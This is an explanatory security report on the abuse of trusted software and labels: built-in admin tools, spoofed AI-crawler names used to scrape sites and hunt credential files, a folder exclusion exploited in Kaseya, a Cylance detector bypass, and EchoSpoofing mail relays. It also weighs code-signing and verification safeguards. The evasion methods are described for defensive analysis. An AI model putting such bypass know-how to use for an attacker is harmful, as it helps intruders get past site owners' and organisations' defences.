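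The reported gap between how often malware and harmless programs use these tools may be slightly too wide, because the researchers left out many cases in which harmless programs used a standard Windows installer. Even the reported gap is too small to justify raising an alarm whenever a program uses one of the tools. Suppose a company examines 1,000 new programs, of which ten are malicious. At these rates, about 20 of the 990 harmless programs and about one of the ten malicious ones will use one of the tools. The alarm would be wrong roughly 20 times out of 21 and would miss the other nine malicious programs.

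The 26.26% also includes some trivial uses. The most common tool in that group was a basic network test, which malware often runs just to create a pause. The study leaves out intruders who type their own commands, as Volt Typhoon's did, so it doesn't measure how often they use such tools.

Security companies publish much higher figures, based on incidents. The Hacker News (2025) published the security firm Bitdefender's analysis of 700,000 incidents. Huntress, which monitors more than four million computers, has published several figures on remote-support software alone.

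| Source | Share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, 2025 | 84% | High-severity incidents, for use of any built-in tool |
| Huntress, for 2025 | 24% | All observed incidents, for abuse of remote-support software |
| Huntress, first quarter of 2026 | 45% | Incidents involving computers, for the same abuse |
| Huntress, 2026 | Almost 40% | Incidents its response team investigates, for the same abuse |

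Bitdefender's 84% covers only the high-severity incidents among the 700,000, and an incident counts if a built-in tool appears anywhere in the chain of events. Serious intrusions have many steps, so the share can be high even if each step rarely involves such a tool. If an attack had 20 independent steps and each had a 10% chance of involving a built-in tool, 88% of attacks would involve at least one. The figure therefore shows that defenders will usually meet these tools in a serious incident, but not that the tools made the attack succeed. Bitdefender's *2025 Cybersecurity Assessment* (2025) describes the finding as a "major threat actor pivot", but a single count can't establish a change over time. Bitdefender also had a commercial interest, because it did the research while developing a product for restricting such tools. KBI Media's *How Analysing 700,000 Security Incidents Helped Our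 Understanding* reproduces the company's statement about this.

Huntress's figures are more informative because they count abuse by attackers and not every appearance of the software. Channel Dive reports that the share of all incidents involving this abuse rose from 7% in 2024 to about a quarter in 2025. The 45% for early 2026 isn't comparable because it leaves out attacks on online accounts, and the "almost 40%" in Huntress's *RMM Abuse Is Up 277%* uses yet another denominator. Abuse of remote-support software probably grew a lot in 2025 and stayed common in 2026, though all of these figures describe one company's customers.

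### What CISA and its partners recommend

The joint guidance makes many recommendations, and most of them serve to make misuse look different from normal work.

It asks organisations to keep a baseline, or record of normal use. For each administrator, this covers their tools, working hours and the computers they connect to. Automated accounts should be even more predictable, since they run the same jobs on a schedule. Organisations should then look more closely at any login that departs from the pattern.

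A baseline of normal activity has weaknesses against a patient intruder. Volt Typhoon appears to have kept its logins to working hours, which would defeat a check on login times. If an intruder has already been present for three years when an organisation draws up its first baseline, some of what it records as normal will be the intruder's activity. The organisation would therefore have to search for existing intruders at the same time.

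The agencies also want organisations to restrict tools to the people who need them. They recommend choosing a small set of administration tools, logging their use in detail, and blocking or raising an alarm on the rest. For remote support, they suggest one product and one backup. Approving a few tools works better than banning them one at a time. IT-Online reported that Sophos found 187 different Microsoft tools in nearly 200 incidents from the first half of 2024, so banning any one would have left attackers with many others. The guidance also suggests giving administrators extra rights only for a particular task and a limited time, so that a stolen password is less useful to an attacker.

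Both measures need central logs. Each computer should send its records to a separate store where nobody can alter them. An intruder then can't erase the evidence by deleting the local copy, and the organisation can keep a longer history than most devices have room for. CISA used old records to find the refund scam months after it started. But default settings often record too little to distinguish an attacker from an administrator, and some suppliers charge extra for fuller logs.

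### The problem of false alarms

Administrators and automated management systems run these tools all day, so alerts on their use would add to the alarms, and defenders say they already have more than they can handle. Barr-Smith and colleagues tested ten antivirus products against six misused tools, and the products detected the misuse in four of the 60 combinations. The researchers told the makers and repeated the tests nine months later, when the products detected 25. But when the researchers changed the malicious program and launched it in the same way, 19 of those 25 went undetected. Many of the products had been detecting the researchers' program instead of the misuse. Some makers said that stricter rules would produce too many false alarms.

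The agencies accept that alarms can become unmanageable, but answer that narrower permissions leave less to watch. Suppose administrators use 20 of a company's 1,000 computers. They run a certain tool 300 times a day, and it runs another 50 times a day on other people's computers, mostly because of old scripts. As long as everyone may use the tool, analysts have 350 events a day to judge and no easy way to rank them. If the company replaces the scripts and allows the tool only on the administrators' computers, the remaining 300 uses all come from those 20 computers, and any attempt to run it on the other 980 is rare enough to investigate.

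This is a good defence against an intruder who has taken over an ordinary employee's computer. It is weaker if the intruder has an administrator's account and works from an administrator's machine, because the intruder's activity can still blend in with those 300 daily uses. Attackers often have a real account. Sophos (2026) traced 67% of the incidents it investigated in 2025 to identity-related attacks, such as the use of stolen passwords. The agencies say that no measure is foolproof. They base their advice on investigations and test attacks, which can show that a weakness is common but not how much a given restriction reduces harm.

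An antivirus company can write one rule for millions of customers, but each organisation has to work out for itself who needs which tool, and some may not be able to. Volt Typhoon's victims included small organisations with limited security staff that provided critical services to larger ones. The agencies found that investigating odd behaviour could take several months in large organisations, where security staff and administrators often work separately. The intruder could extend their access during that time.

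## What goes wrong when a trusted scanner, sender or folder is recognised by its label?

If a control recognises a trusted scanner, sender or folder only by its label, anyone who uses the label gets the same treatment, without needing a stolen key or a false identity. A copied code signature fails when Windows checks it against the program, but a name alone gives the control nothing to check. Web crawlers are the best-documented case. Attackers have posed as AI companies' crawlers to copy websites' content and look for passwords.

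### Crawlers that announce their own names

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically, for example to build a search index. Each of its requests includes a user agent, a line of text that names the software. Anthropic's crawler uses the name ClaudeBot, and OpenAI uses ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page for a ChatGPT user. Many sites exempt such crawlers from their defences against automated traffic because they want to appear in search results and AI answers. But the sender writes the user agent, so any program can use these names.

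HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) covers two weeks of traffic in July 2025 that was labelled as coming from 16 AI crawlers. The company, which sells bot detection, counted a request as forged if it came from outside the network addresses that the crawler's operator had documented. By this test, 5.7% of all the requests were forged, as were about 16.5% of those labelled ChatGPT-User.

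Most of the forged traffic was copying content in bulk. One luxury property listing received more than 54,000 forged requests on a single site, and three of a company's earnings reports received between 31,000 and 43,000 each. HUMAN Security suspected rival estate agencies were behind the property requests. It also thought impostors preferred to pose as crawlers like ChatGPT-User because sites tend to welcome them, and because their visits depend on what people ask and so are irregular, which makes forged visits easy to hide among them.

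The 5.7% figure depends heavily on one crawler. HUMAN Security counted just over 2 million forged requests a day, and about 1.99 million of them used the name ChatGPT-User. Well over 99% of those came from the Microsoft cloud network that OpenAI's real crawler uses. The company concluded that the impostors had rented machines there on purpose, often with addresses close to OpenAI's official ones, to fool sites that check the network but not the exact address.

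The supposedly forged traffic may have been genuine. The three nearby addresses that HUMAN Security gives as examples all end in zero. Some logging systems replace the last part of an address with zero to protect visitors' privacy, and a genuine OpenAI address altered this way could fall just outside the official ranges. But the supposedly forged traffic stayed at about 2 million requests a day while the genuine traffic varied between 9 and 12 million. Mislabelled genuine requests should have varied too.

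Counting every unverified request as an impostor can greatly overestimate impersonation. A later study, *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), examined one website's logs and found that the site's network provider had not verified 50.6% of the requests in ChatGPT-User's name. However, only 1.0% of all requests in that name were both unverified and from outside the networks that OpenAI is known to use. For Googlebot, Google's search crawler, the figures were 45.3% and 1.4%. Most of the unverified Googlebot entries from Google's own network had a matching verified entry for the same page within a minute, so they were probably duplicate records of the same visit.

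*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found little impersonation of crawlers at one institution. If a crawler sent at least 90% of its traffic from one network, the study treated visits from other networks as probable forgeries. These made up 33 of 9,103 visits under the name Googlebot (0.4%) and 381 of 15,132 under the name Baiduspider, the crawler for the Chinese search engine Baidu (2.5%). The paper notes that the institution may already have been filtering out impostors. The method also can't detect an impostor who rents a machine on the same network as the real crawler, and HUMAN Security found that nearly all the forged ChatGPT-User traffic came from the real crawler's network.

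### Forged crawlers that look for secrets

Requests that no real crawler would make are better evidence of impersonation. GreyNoise's *Threat actors posing as AI crawlers* (2026) describes a group of scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. The scanners requested files from websites that hold passwords, cloud access keys and private keys. Such files should never be public, but careless administrators sometimes leave them where anyone can download them. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026) dates the GreyNoise report to 28 August.

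Six of the names belong to crawlers or services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Traffic using these names came from the same 824 addresses, in almost equal volume for each. GreyNoise, which monitors scanning across the internet, compared these addresses with the lists that the four companies publish and found no match. The forged ClaudeBot name was identical to the real one.

The operator made a mistake in using Google-Extended, one of the six names. Site owners use it to keep their content out of AI training, but no Google crawler identifies itself with it. All 263,849 sessions under that name were therefore forgeries, and a site could have rejected them without checking their IP addresses.

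The scanners also never requested robots.txt, the file that lists a site's rules for automated visitors, while using the six forged names. Well-behaved crawlers read this file, and Anthropic's real crawler requested it more than any other file. An impostor could easily request robots.txt first, but hiding the requests for passwords would be much harder, since those were the purpose of the visit.

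GreyNoise saw the requests but had no evidence that any site returned a secret. It is also unclear how much the forged names helped. The same scanning software used more than 1,500 names over 90 days, mostly those of ordinary browsers. The operator may have been trying to get through exceptions for AI crawlers, or just changing names often to avoid being recognised.

Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* also reports more than 6 million requests that probed for private files under the names of AI crawlers. In early September 2026, GreyNoise's *At The Edge* (2026) found nine rented machines that used Googlebot's name to look for secrets. They sent about two thirds of the forged search-crawler traffic that GreyNoise observed. Any site that relaxes its rate limits or keeps fewer logs for Googlebot would have done so for these machines too.

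Blocking the nine machines would be simple, but the 824 addresses were spread over 795 separate address ranges. A site that listed known impostors would have to keep adding to the list. It is much easier to check whether a visitor's address is on the real crawler's list, and this check catches an impostor even on the first visit from a new address.

### Vulnerability scanners

Companies also make exceptions for vulnerability scanners, which test websites for security flaws by sending requests that a firewall might otherwise block.

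AppCheck, which sells a security scanner, advises customers to allowlist it by source address rather than by user agent, the name a program sends with its web requests. The scanner uses several names and sometimes puts unexpected content in that field as a test, so a rule that matches one name would miss some of its requests. AppCheck also warns that an attacker who found one of these names in a company's logs could use it to get past the firewall.

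AppCheck warns that attackers could imitate an allowlisted scanner, but gives no example. There is much less public evidence of this than of attackers imitating crawlers. It may not be rare, though, because each company makes its own exception for its own scanner, and evidence of abuse would mostly be in private logs.

Attackers also use ordinary scanners without permission, which misuses a trusted tool rather than copying its label. *Scan Me If You Can* (Li, Amin Azad and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 scanners with 159 people who used the same websites. Most scanners sent more than 1,000 requests in a typical run, and one sent about 220,000. The paper's detection system told scanners from people with over 99% accuracy, and because it relied on behaviour, a scanner could not avoid it just by changing the name it announced. But if an attacker and a hired tester run the same scanner, their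 traffic may look much the same, so the site's operators need to know whether its owner ordered the scan. An AI company needs the same information when a user merely claims to be a security tester.

### A folder, a correction and a mail relay

A file's location can also serve as a label. In July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in Kaseya VSA, a product for managing other companies' computers, and used it to distribute the REvil ransomware. Kaseya had advised customers to exclude the product's working folder from antivirus scanning, and the ransomware arrived in that folder. The exclusion applied to any file there, regardless of who had put it there or what it contained.

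Kaseya told customers to shut down their servers the same day and released a fix nine days later. It estimated that the attack affected up to 1,500 businesses. The criminals also switched off parts of Microsoft Defender, so it is hard to say how many computers antivirus software would have protected if it had been scanning the folder.

Cylance's antivirus software, which used machine learning to score files, had an exception built into the detector. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that the product had a further mechanism, apparently meant to correct false alarms, that favoured certain programs, including a video game. When they added text from the game to 384 malicious files, the product classified nearly 90% of them as harmless.

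Cylance trusted files that resembled the game without checking that they were the game. A hash or a verified signature would have reliably identified the game, but either would have covered fewer of the harmless programs that the correction was meant to help. Cylance denied that the technique was a universal bypass but changed its product. The researchers had demonstrated a weakness rather than an attack on customers.

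The 2024 campaign that the security firm Guardio Labs named EchoSpoofing reached the public. Large companies send email through Proofpoint's relays, which are servers that pass messages on. Many of these companies wrote their email in Microsoft 365, so they had set the relays to accept messages from there. But the setting could cover all of Microsoft 365, including other people's accounts.

Spammers used their own Microsoft 365 accounts to send messages that claimed to come from companies such as Disney and Nike. The companies' Proofpoint relays accepted the messages and added the companies' genuine signatures, so recipients' mail systems had good reason to treat them as authentic. As with SolarWinds, the fault occurred before signing. Guardio Labs estimated that the campaign sent an average of 3 million messages a day from January 2024. It lasted about half a year, until Proofpoint gave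 customers a way to specify which Microsoft 365 organisations could use their relay.

Proofpoint's customers had in effect trusted everyone who rented services from Microsoft. A website makes the same mistake if it accepts any request labelled ChatGPT-User that comes from Microsoft's cloud.

### Three ways to verify a crawler

The simplest check is for the website to compare each visitor's address with the address ranges that the crawler's operator publishes. An impostor can write any name in a request, but it can't simply claim somebody else's address, because the website's replies would go to that address instead.

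When a site checks a crawler's IP address against a published list, a match proves only that the request came from a listed address, so the check depends on the list being accurate. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that a crawler's operator often rents its addresses from a cloud company, and little connects the published list to the firm using them. If the operator gives up an address and forgets to remove it from the list, the next customer may inherit the crawler's privileges. A site with an old copy of the list can also block the real crawler.

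Even an accurate address list causes some false alarms. Cloudflare's *Fake bot managed rules* describes rules that flag visitors who use Google's or Microsoft's crawler names from unverified addresses. Some legitimate Google Cloud services use a Google-related name from outside the usual address ranges, so the rules flag them as fake.

A website can use a two-way name lookup instead of keeping a list of addresses. In the procedure Google recommends for occasional checks, the website looks up the name registered for the visitor's address and confirms that it belongs to one of Google's domains. It then looks up that name and confirms that it leads back to the same address. The second step is needed because whoever controls an address can register a misleading name for it, but only Google can make a name in its own domain point to that address.

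A match proves that the address belongs to a machine Google recognises as part of its network, but not that Google decided to make the visit. One of the accepted domains also covers requests from customers' websites on Google's cloud, such as when a user asks one of those sites to fetch a news feed. The website being visited therefore has to check the exact type of name, not just whether Google owns the domain.

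In the newest method, Web Bot Auth, the crawler's operator signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls. The website fetches the public key to check the signature. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, write that a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't establish who runs the crawler, whether the crawler is harmless or whether the website's owner has authorised the visit.

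No certificate authority checks the operator's identity, as one would before issuing a code-signing certificate. An operator with a bad reputation can start again with a new web address. The method is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them each time.

Stolen keys are a problem too, because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke them, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. The operator can remove a stolen key from its web address, but each website may go on accepting the key until it next refreshes its copy. Someone who captures a signed request can also resend it until the signature expires. The draft standard recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

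| Check | What a match proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announced name | Nothing about the sender | Everything else |
| Published address range | The request came from an address the operator lists | Whether the list is current and whether anyone else uses the address |
| Two-way name lookup | The address and the operator's domain point to each other | Who caused the machine to make the request |
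| Signed request | Someone with a key published at that web address signed it | Who that is, what they intend and whether the request is a repeat |

### Which checks sites use in 2026

In 2026, sites still usually verify bots by their names and addresses. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* calls these checks the "de facto standard" and advises sites to keep using them alongside signatures. Support varies by company. *The AI User-Agent Landscape in 2026* (Manic, 2026) found in the spring that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity published address lists for their crawlers, while Anthropic and Meta did not. Anthropic had published one by August, when GreyNoise used it. Google, Apple and Amazon supported name lookups.

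Signed requests are in use but at an early stage. According to Rijo, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and an Amazon service for running AI agents sign their requests, and Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. The IETF, an internet standards body, adopted the method as a working draft only on 1 September 2026. Google signs some requests from some of its agents but doesn't say what share.

Signatures can already help a website recognise a genuine visitor, but a missing signature exposes an impostor only if the operator signs every request. Google leaves some of an agent's requests unsigned, so a website can't reject an unsigned request in that agent's name without risking blocking the real agent. An impostor can therefore leave out the signature, and the website has to fall back on checking the address the request came from.

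### Verified crawlers that misbehave

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, maintains a shared allowlist of crawlers and other automated visitors. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for joining. The operator must identify its bot through a signature, a published address list with a stable name, or a name lookup. The bot must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt and making requests at a reasonable rate.

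Cloudflare can remove a bot if its traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, if an attacker breaks into the machines at its addresses, or if its operator lists addresses that others also use. Manic reports that Cloudflare removed Perplexity in August 2025 after finding that the company also used undeclared crawlers to get around sites' rules. Better verification of Perplexity's declared crawlers would not have revealed this, because the undeclared crawlers didn't use the declared ones' names.

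Applications to join Cloudflare's list of verified bots have grown about sevenfold since 2023, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic*. Cloudflare staff used to review each application by hand, but software now tests whether the bot's claimed method of identification works. The test is quick, but it can't cover behaviour, because a new bot has no record to examine yet. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* announced that the company would keep evaluating bots after admitting them, on the grounds that "identity alone doesn't guarantee a bot will behave responsibly".

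Bots that act for many people are harder to judge. Cloudflare separates bots run by a single operator from what it calls intermediaries, such as an AI agent that browses for its users. A website's owner may have good reason to trust the company that runs the agent, but knows nothing about the person giving the instructions. If one user in 10,000 misuses the agent, blocking the agent shuts out the other 9,999, and allowing it lets the abuser in under the company's verified name. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the user behind each request, so that a website can block one person without blocking the whole service.

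## Which safeguards reduced abuse of trusted software?

None of the main safeguards for trusted software has a well-measured effect on abuse. Application control probably has the best evidence, from an Australian government review of real intrusions, but that review covered four measures together. Keeping signing keys in hardware very likely made them harder to steal, but impostors kept getting certificates in the names of real firms. Shorter certificate lifetimes and Google's identity checks on Android developers are too recent to judge.

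Attackers also switch methods, so a safeguard can block one method without reducing total abuse. Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious programs that attackers had signed in more than one way. Five first carried invalid signatures, and the attackers moved on to more sophisticated methods after antivirus engines detected the programs.

| Safeguard | Routes it addresses | Evidence of an effect | Main side effects |
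|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys kept in hardware | Stolen credential | Plausible, not measured | Awkward for small or scattered teams |
| 460-day limit on certificates | Stolen credential | Too recent to judge | More renewals, and perhaps more warnings |
| Higher certificate fees | False identity | None found, in a weak test | Hardest on hobbyists |
| Reputation earned by track record | Mainly false identity | Indirect, from criminals' prices | Warnings on new and little-used programs |
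| Apple's notarisation, a scan before release | False identity, some stolen credentials | Known failures, no success rate | Yearly fee, no anonymous publishing |
| Android developer verification | False identity | Too recent to judge | Loss of anonymity |
| Application control | All but copied labels, depending on the list | A review of real intrusions, for four measures together | Heavy upkeep |
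| Public logs of signatures | Stolen credential, some false identities | Individual cases | Signers' details may stay public |

### Keeping keys in hardware

Until June 2023, a publisher with an ordinary certificate could keep its private key as a file on a computer. Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) notes that such keys were easy to share, which increased the risk of theft. Extended-validation certificates already had stricter rules. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-13* (2022) applied the same rules to ordinary certificates and required CAs to verify that each key was in suitable hardware. Publishers may use their own hardware device or a cloud service that holds the key in a hardware module.

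A thief can't copy a signing key out of a hardware security module, so a rule requiring developers to keep their keys in one should prevent many thefts. It wouldn't prevent attacks like the one on SolarWinds, in which the company itself unknowingly signed software that attackers had tampered with.

Nobody seems to have measured how many thefts the rule prevented. Zhao and colleagues call it a notable improvement but don't compare theft before and after it. Their data could hardly have supported that comparison, because the malware they studied was collected no later than October 2024, when certificates issued before the rule could still be valid. Certificates could last 39 months at the time, so one issued at the end of May 2023, with its key in an ordinary file, could remain valid until the end of August 2026.

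The evidence about what the rule didn't stop is better. Sawabe and colleagues tracked 34 certificates used to sign malicious installation packages, and 32 first appeared on such packages after the rule took effect. Nearly all the certificates were newly issued, so most must have been issued under the rule. Sellers had probably obtained them by impersonating real firms, and an impostor who does this receives the hardware key along with the certificate.

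Zhao and colleagues also report a noticeable increase in certificates obtained with stolen or invented identities, which would fit a move away from stealing existing certificates. However, their classification depends on the reasons certificate authorities give for revocation. Authorities now give reasons more often, so some of the increase may just reflect better record-keeping.

The rule is a nuisance for small teams. In *Code signing and ov/ev certificates* (2025), a discussion on a software developers' forum, one developer complained that USB tokens are "not ideal for devs in different locations", and another replied that a cloud-hosted key worked well. DigiCert (2022) defended the rule by saying that the working group had spent a year on the details and had carefully weighed the burden. A cloud-hosted key solves the distance problem, but a small developer still has to set it up and pay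 for it.

### Shorter certificate lifetimes

In October 2025, CAs and Microsoft voted to cut the maximum life of a signing certificate from 39 months to 460 days, starting on 1 March 2026. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), Microsoft proposed the change, seven CAs voted for it and two abstained. Certificates issued before March 2026 keep their original expiry dates, so the last 39-month certificates will expire in about May 2029.

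The limit on certificate lifetimes gives a thief less time to use a stolen key. Someone who steals a key a month after the certificate was issued could once have used it for up to 38 months, and can now use it for about 14. This helps if nobody notices the theft, but 14 months is still plenty of time to sign malware, and timestamped files stay valid after the certificate expires. The hardware rule should also have reduced the number of copied keys, so the limit now applies to fewer cases.

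The new limit mostly changes what honest publishers do. It does very little to stop false identities, because impostors already preferred one-year certificates. All the certificates that Sawabe and colleagues studied were valid for one year, even though they were issued well before the limit took effect.

It is too early to say how thieves have responded. Microsoft's signing service takes the same idea much further with 72-hour certificates, but Fox Tempest got around them by using false identities.

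### Do higher fees deter attackers?

Zhao and colleagues compared the ten largest CAs and found no significant relationship between price and the number of certificates abused (p = 0.262), although a higher fee might discourage people who need a steady supply. If price and abuse were unrelated, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 26% of the time.

This is weak evidence that fees don't work. With only ten CAs, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, to be statistically significant in an ordinary test. The number of abused certificates also depends on how many a CA issues, whatever it charges. And the count presumably includes stolen certificates, for which the thief paid the CA nothing.

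The prices criminals paid each other are more informative. Even Fox Tempest's lowest price was more than nine times what DigiCert charged for a one-year certificate. A ransomware group could still easily afford DigiCert's certificate if the price doubled. Price does seem to matter somewhat to impostors, since they mostly buy the shortest-lived certificates. But a fee high enough to deter them would deter nearly every hobbyist first, because hobbyists often earn nothing from their programs.

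### Reputation instead of extended validation

From about 2013 to about 2019, a publisher could in effect buy a good reputation on Windows with an extended-validation certificate, according to text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), a blog post by a developer who works on Microsoft Defender.

The change is easy to misdate to 2024, when Microsoft made a different change to code signing. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* for certificate authorities (CAs) state that from February 2024 it would no longer recognise extended-validation certificates as a separate class for code signing. Microsoft planned to remove the technical markers for these certificates from its list of trusted root certificates that August. In *Microsoft Face to Face Presentation*, Sokol (2024) told CAs that Microsoft had postponed the removal, tentatively until February 2025, because people inside and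 outside the company had asked for more time. Driver publishers still need extended-validation certificates.

A reputation system mainly addresses false identities, since an impostor starts with no track record, whereas a thief benefits from the key owner's.

An underground seller charged double for a certificate with a good reputation, which is the best sign that SmartScreen hinders attackers. Buyers probably wouldn't have paid that much if SmartScreen's warnings made no difference. The price doesn't show how many infections the warnings prevented.

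Nobody has measured what happened after extended validation lost its advantage, but sellers kept offering it. One supplier that Sawabe and colleagues studied advertised both ordinary and extended-validation certificates, and cited getting past SmartScreen as a reason to sign malware. All seven GlobalSign certificates in their sample used extended validation, and details they had in common suggested that one person had obtained them. Perhaps buyers had not heard about the change, or thought the certificates would still help malware get past other security products.

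Ending the automatic reputation that came with extended-validation certificates was arguably fairer to individuals. text/plain's *Authenticode in 2024* (2024) notes that these certificates were not generally available to them. Now everyone has to earn reputation, which is slow for a program with few users. If it takes 300 clean installations, a program that 10 people install each week will need 30 weeks.

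Some developers report waits of about that length. In *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates*, another forum discussion, one developer was still seeing warnings after seven weeks, and another said the warnings had stopped after seven months. abareplace (2026), in *SmartScreen false positives*, complained that Windows warned users about a validly signed program that was also in Microsoft's store, and that attempts to contact the company had been unsuccessful. These are individual complaints, and people whose programs run without warnings have little reason to post.

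The 460-day limit on certificates may make this worse. text/plain advises publishers to use one certificate for as long as possible, because a new one may have to rebuild its reputation. If the warnings last seven months each time, they will cover nearly half of a certificate's life. Publishers can shorten the wait by keeping the same identity details when they renew.

Microsoft says developers can avoid the warnings completely by publishing through its store. For those who don't want to, it recommends its own signing service, which costs about $10 a month, much less than most certificates. Programs signed that way still have to build a reputation.

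### Apple's notarisation

Apple checks the program as well as the publisher. Since macOS Catalina came out in 2019, Macs have by default refused to open newly built software from outside the App Store unless Apple has notarised it. To get a program notarised, the developer signs it and uploads it to Apple, which scans it automatically for malicious content and signing problems, with no human review. If the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket that the user's Mac can check.

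This makes a false identity harder to abuse, because getting an account is no longer enough. It can also help after a theft, because Apple keeps a record of everything submitted under a developer's account. The developer can check that record for programs they didn't make, and Apple can withdraw approval from one program without revoking the certificate.

But malware has passed the scan. In August 2020, Peter Dantini noticed that a website imitating a popular Mac tool was distributing notarised adware. The Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle identified the adware as Shlayer, one of the most common threats to Macs at the time. Apple revoked the certificates on 28 August. Two days later, the same campaign was distributing newly notarised copies.

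In December 2025, the security firm Jamf reported that Apple had also notarised a program used to install MacSync, which steals passwords and other data. The program downloaded the malicious code after the user opened it, so Apple's scan had examined only the downloader. Apple revoked the program's certificate after Jamf reported it. Any scan before release has this weakness, because a program can behave differently later.

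These cases show that the scan can fail, but not how often. Working that out would require knowing how much malware Apple rejected and how much attackers chose not to submit. Some attackers avoid notarisation by persuading people to override the Mac's protections. Apple made that harder in 2024 by requiring users to go into system settings to open a program that isn't notarised.

Honest developers need a paid account, normally $99 a year, and must identify themselves to Apple. These requirements are a small burden for a company but a real obstacle for someone who gives software away or wants to stay anonymous. Apple responds that the scan is quick and automatic and, unlike App Store review, doesn't judge what a program is for.

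### Google's identity checks for Android developers

Google is extending identity checks to developers who distribute Android apps outside its store. Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps* reports that they must provide a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and possibly a government ID. They must also register each app. The rules apply to certified devices, which ship with Google's services. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate by F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

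The checks began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The first phase covers installations from seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store (Forsythe, 2026, *Android developer verification*). Google will start checking installations from the same seven stores worldwide in January 2027 and extend the checks to every source of apps over several months, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

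Google's main evidence comes from an earlier announcement, *Android developer verification*, which reports over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources (those outside the store) than on Google Play. But besides checking developers' identities, Google reviews the apps on Google Play and removes bad ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from knowing who the developers are.

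We also can't learn much from the first phase, because Google had already verified most developers on Google Play, and the apps it worries about most come from outside the big stores. We should learn more when the rule reaches those apps. One thing to look for is impostors supplying the details of real companies, as they have often done with the CAs that issue code-signing certificates, which ask for similar details. Identity checks should still stop some people from returning under a new name every week, but they will probably create a demand for borrowed identities.

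Google says that registered apps make up over 99% of Android installations, but many developers could still be affected. For example, if one registered app has a million installations and 1,000 unregistered hobby apps have ten each, the hobby apps account for just under 1% of installations but nearly all of the apps.

Google has made several concessions to developers. According to Pogorelec, registration takes less than ten minutes, and students and hobbyists can use a limited account without paying a fee or showing a government ID. Google raised the limit on these accounts from 20 devices to 50, which is enough to share an app with friends but too few to publish one anonymously to the general public.

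Anyone can still install an unregistered app through what Google calls the advanced flow. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the extra friction as deliberate, and *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that it includes a 24-hour wait. The wait is a sensible answer to criminals who talk victims through an installation over the phone, because it gives the victim a day to think or ask someone. It is also a heavy burden for honest anonymous developers, since many potential users will give up. A developer of an app for dissidents may have good reasons not to give Google a legal name, and the advanced flow is then the only practical way to reach ordinary users.

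### Application control

The measures so far all apply to publishers. Application control applies to the computer where the software runs, and lets an organisation block a program even if its signature is valid. An attacker then gains no advantage from a new certificate in the name of a firm the organisation doesn't know, unless the allowlist accepts every signed program.

Australia's government has promoted application control more persistently than most. The agency now called the Australian Signals Directorate reviewed the intrusions it had responded to in 2011 and judged that four measures together would have dealt with at least 85% of them: application control, prompt updates to applications, prompt updates to operating systems, and limits on administrator accounts.

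Unlike most of the other safeguards, these four measures have evidence from real intrusions. But the 85% is the agency's judgement about what would have happened, and the agency didn't compare organisations that had the measures with similar ones that lacked them. The figure also doesn't show how much each measure contributed, and updates alone might have stopped many of the same intrusions. The figure is 15 years old, so it predates much of the shift to misusing trusted tools.

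Attackers have got around application control in at least two ways. They have used programs already on the list, as Volt Typhoon did with Windows' own tools, and taken over a publisher that the list trusts, as in the Bit9 case. In later guidance, the directorate took account of the first method by telling organisations, at the higher levels, to add Microsoft's blocklists of commonly misused programs and vulnerable drivers to their application control.

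The upkeep has been a problem even for governments. Australia made the four measures mandatory for its federal agencies in 2013. In 2014, the national auditor examined seven agencies and found that none fully complied. Supporters reply that an organisation can start with its most exposed computers and first run the control in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. This makes mistakes less disruptive, but somebody still has to keep the list up to date.

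Application control also puts small developers at a disadvantage. An administrator is more likely to approve a well-known firm's program than to investigate an obscure one, and the obscure program's developer may never learn why a customer couldn't run it.

### Public logs of signatures

Many victims of key theft didn't know about it until somebody told them. A public log of signatures could let them find out for themselves. Sigstore, a free service used mainly for open-source software, keeps such a log. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as email, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer signs the software, and Sigstore records the signature in a log that anyone can read and nobody can alter unnoticed. The developer then discards the key, leaving no long-lived key to steal.

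Suppose a project has made 30 releases and the log shows 31 signatures in its name. The extra one may be a mistake, but it gives the project a reason to investigate. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign software, but not without leaving a record in the log.

In December 2024, attackers compromised the automated build process of Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for image recognition, and used it to publish malicious releases. A few days later they published more using a stolen access token. The public records showed that the first releases had come from the project's own build process and the later ones hadn't, which helped investigators reconstruct the attack. But the records for the first releases were genuine, so checking them would not have protected users from those releases.

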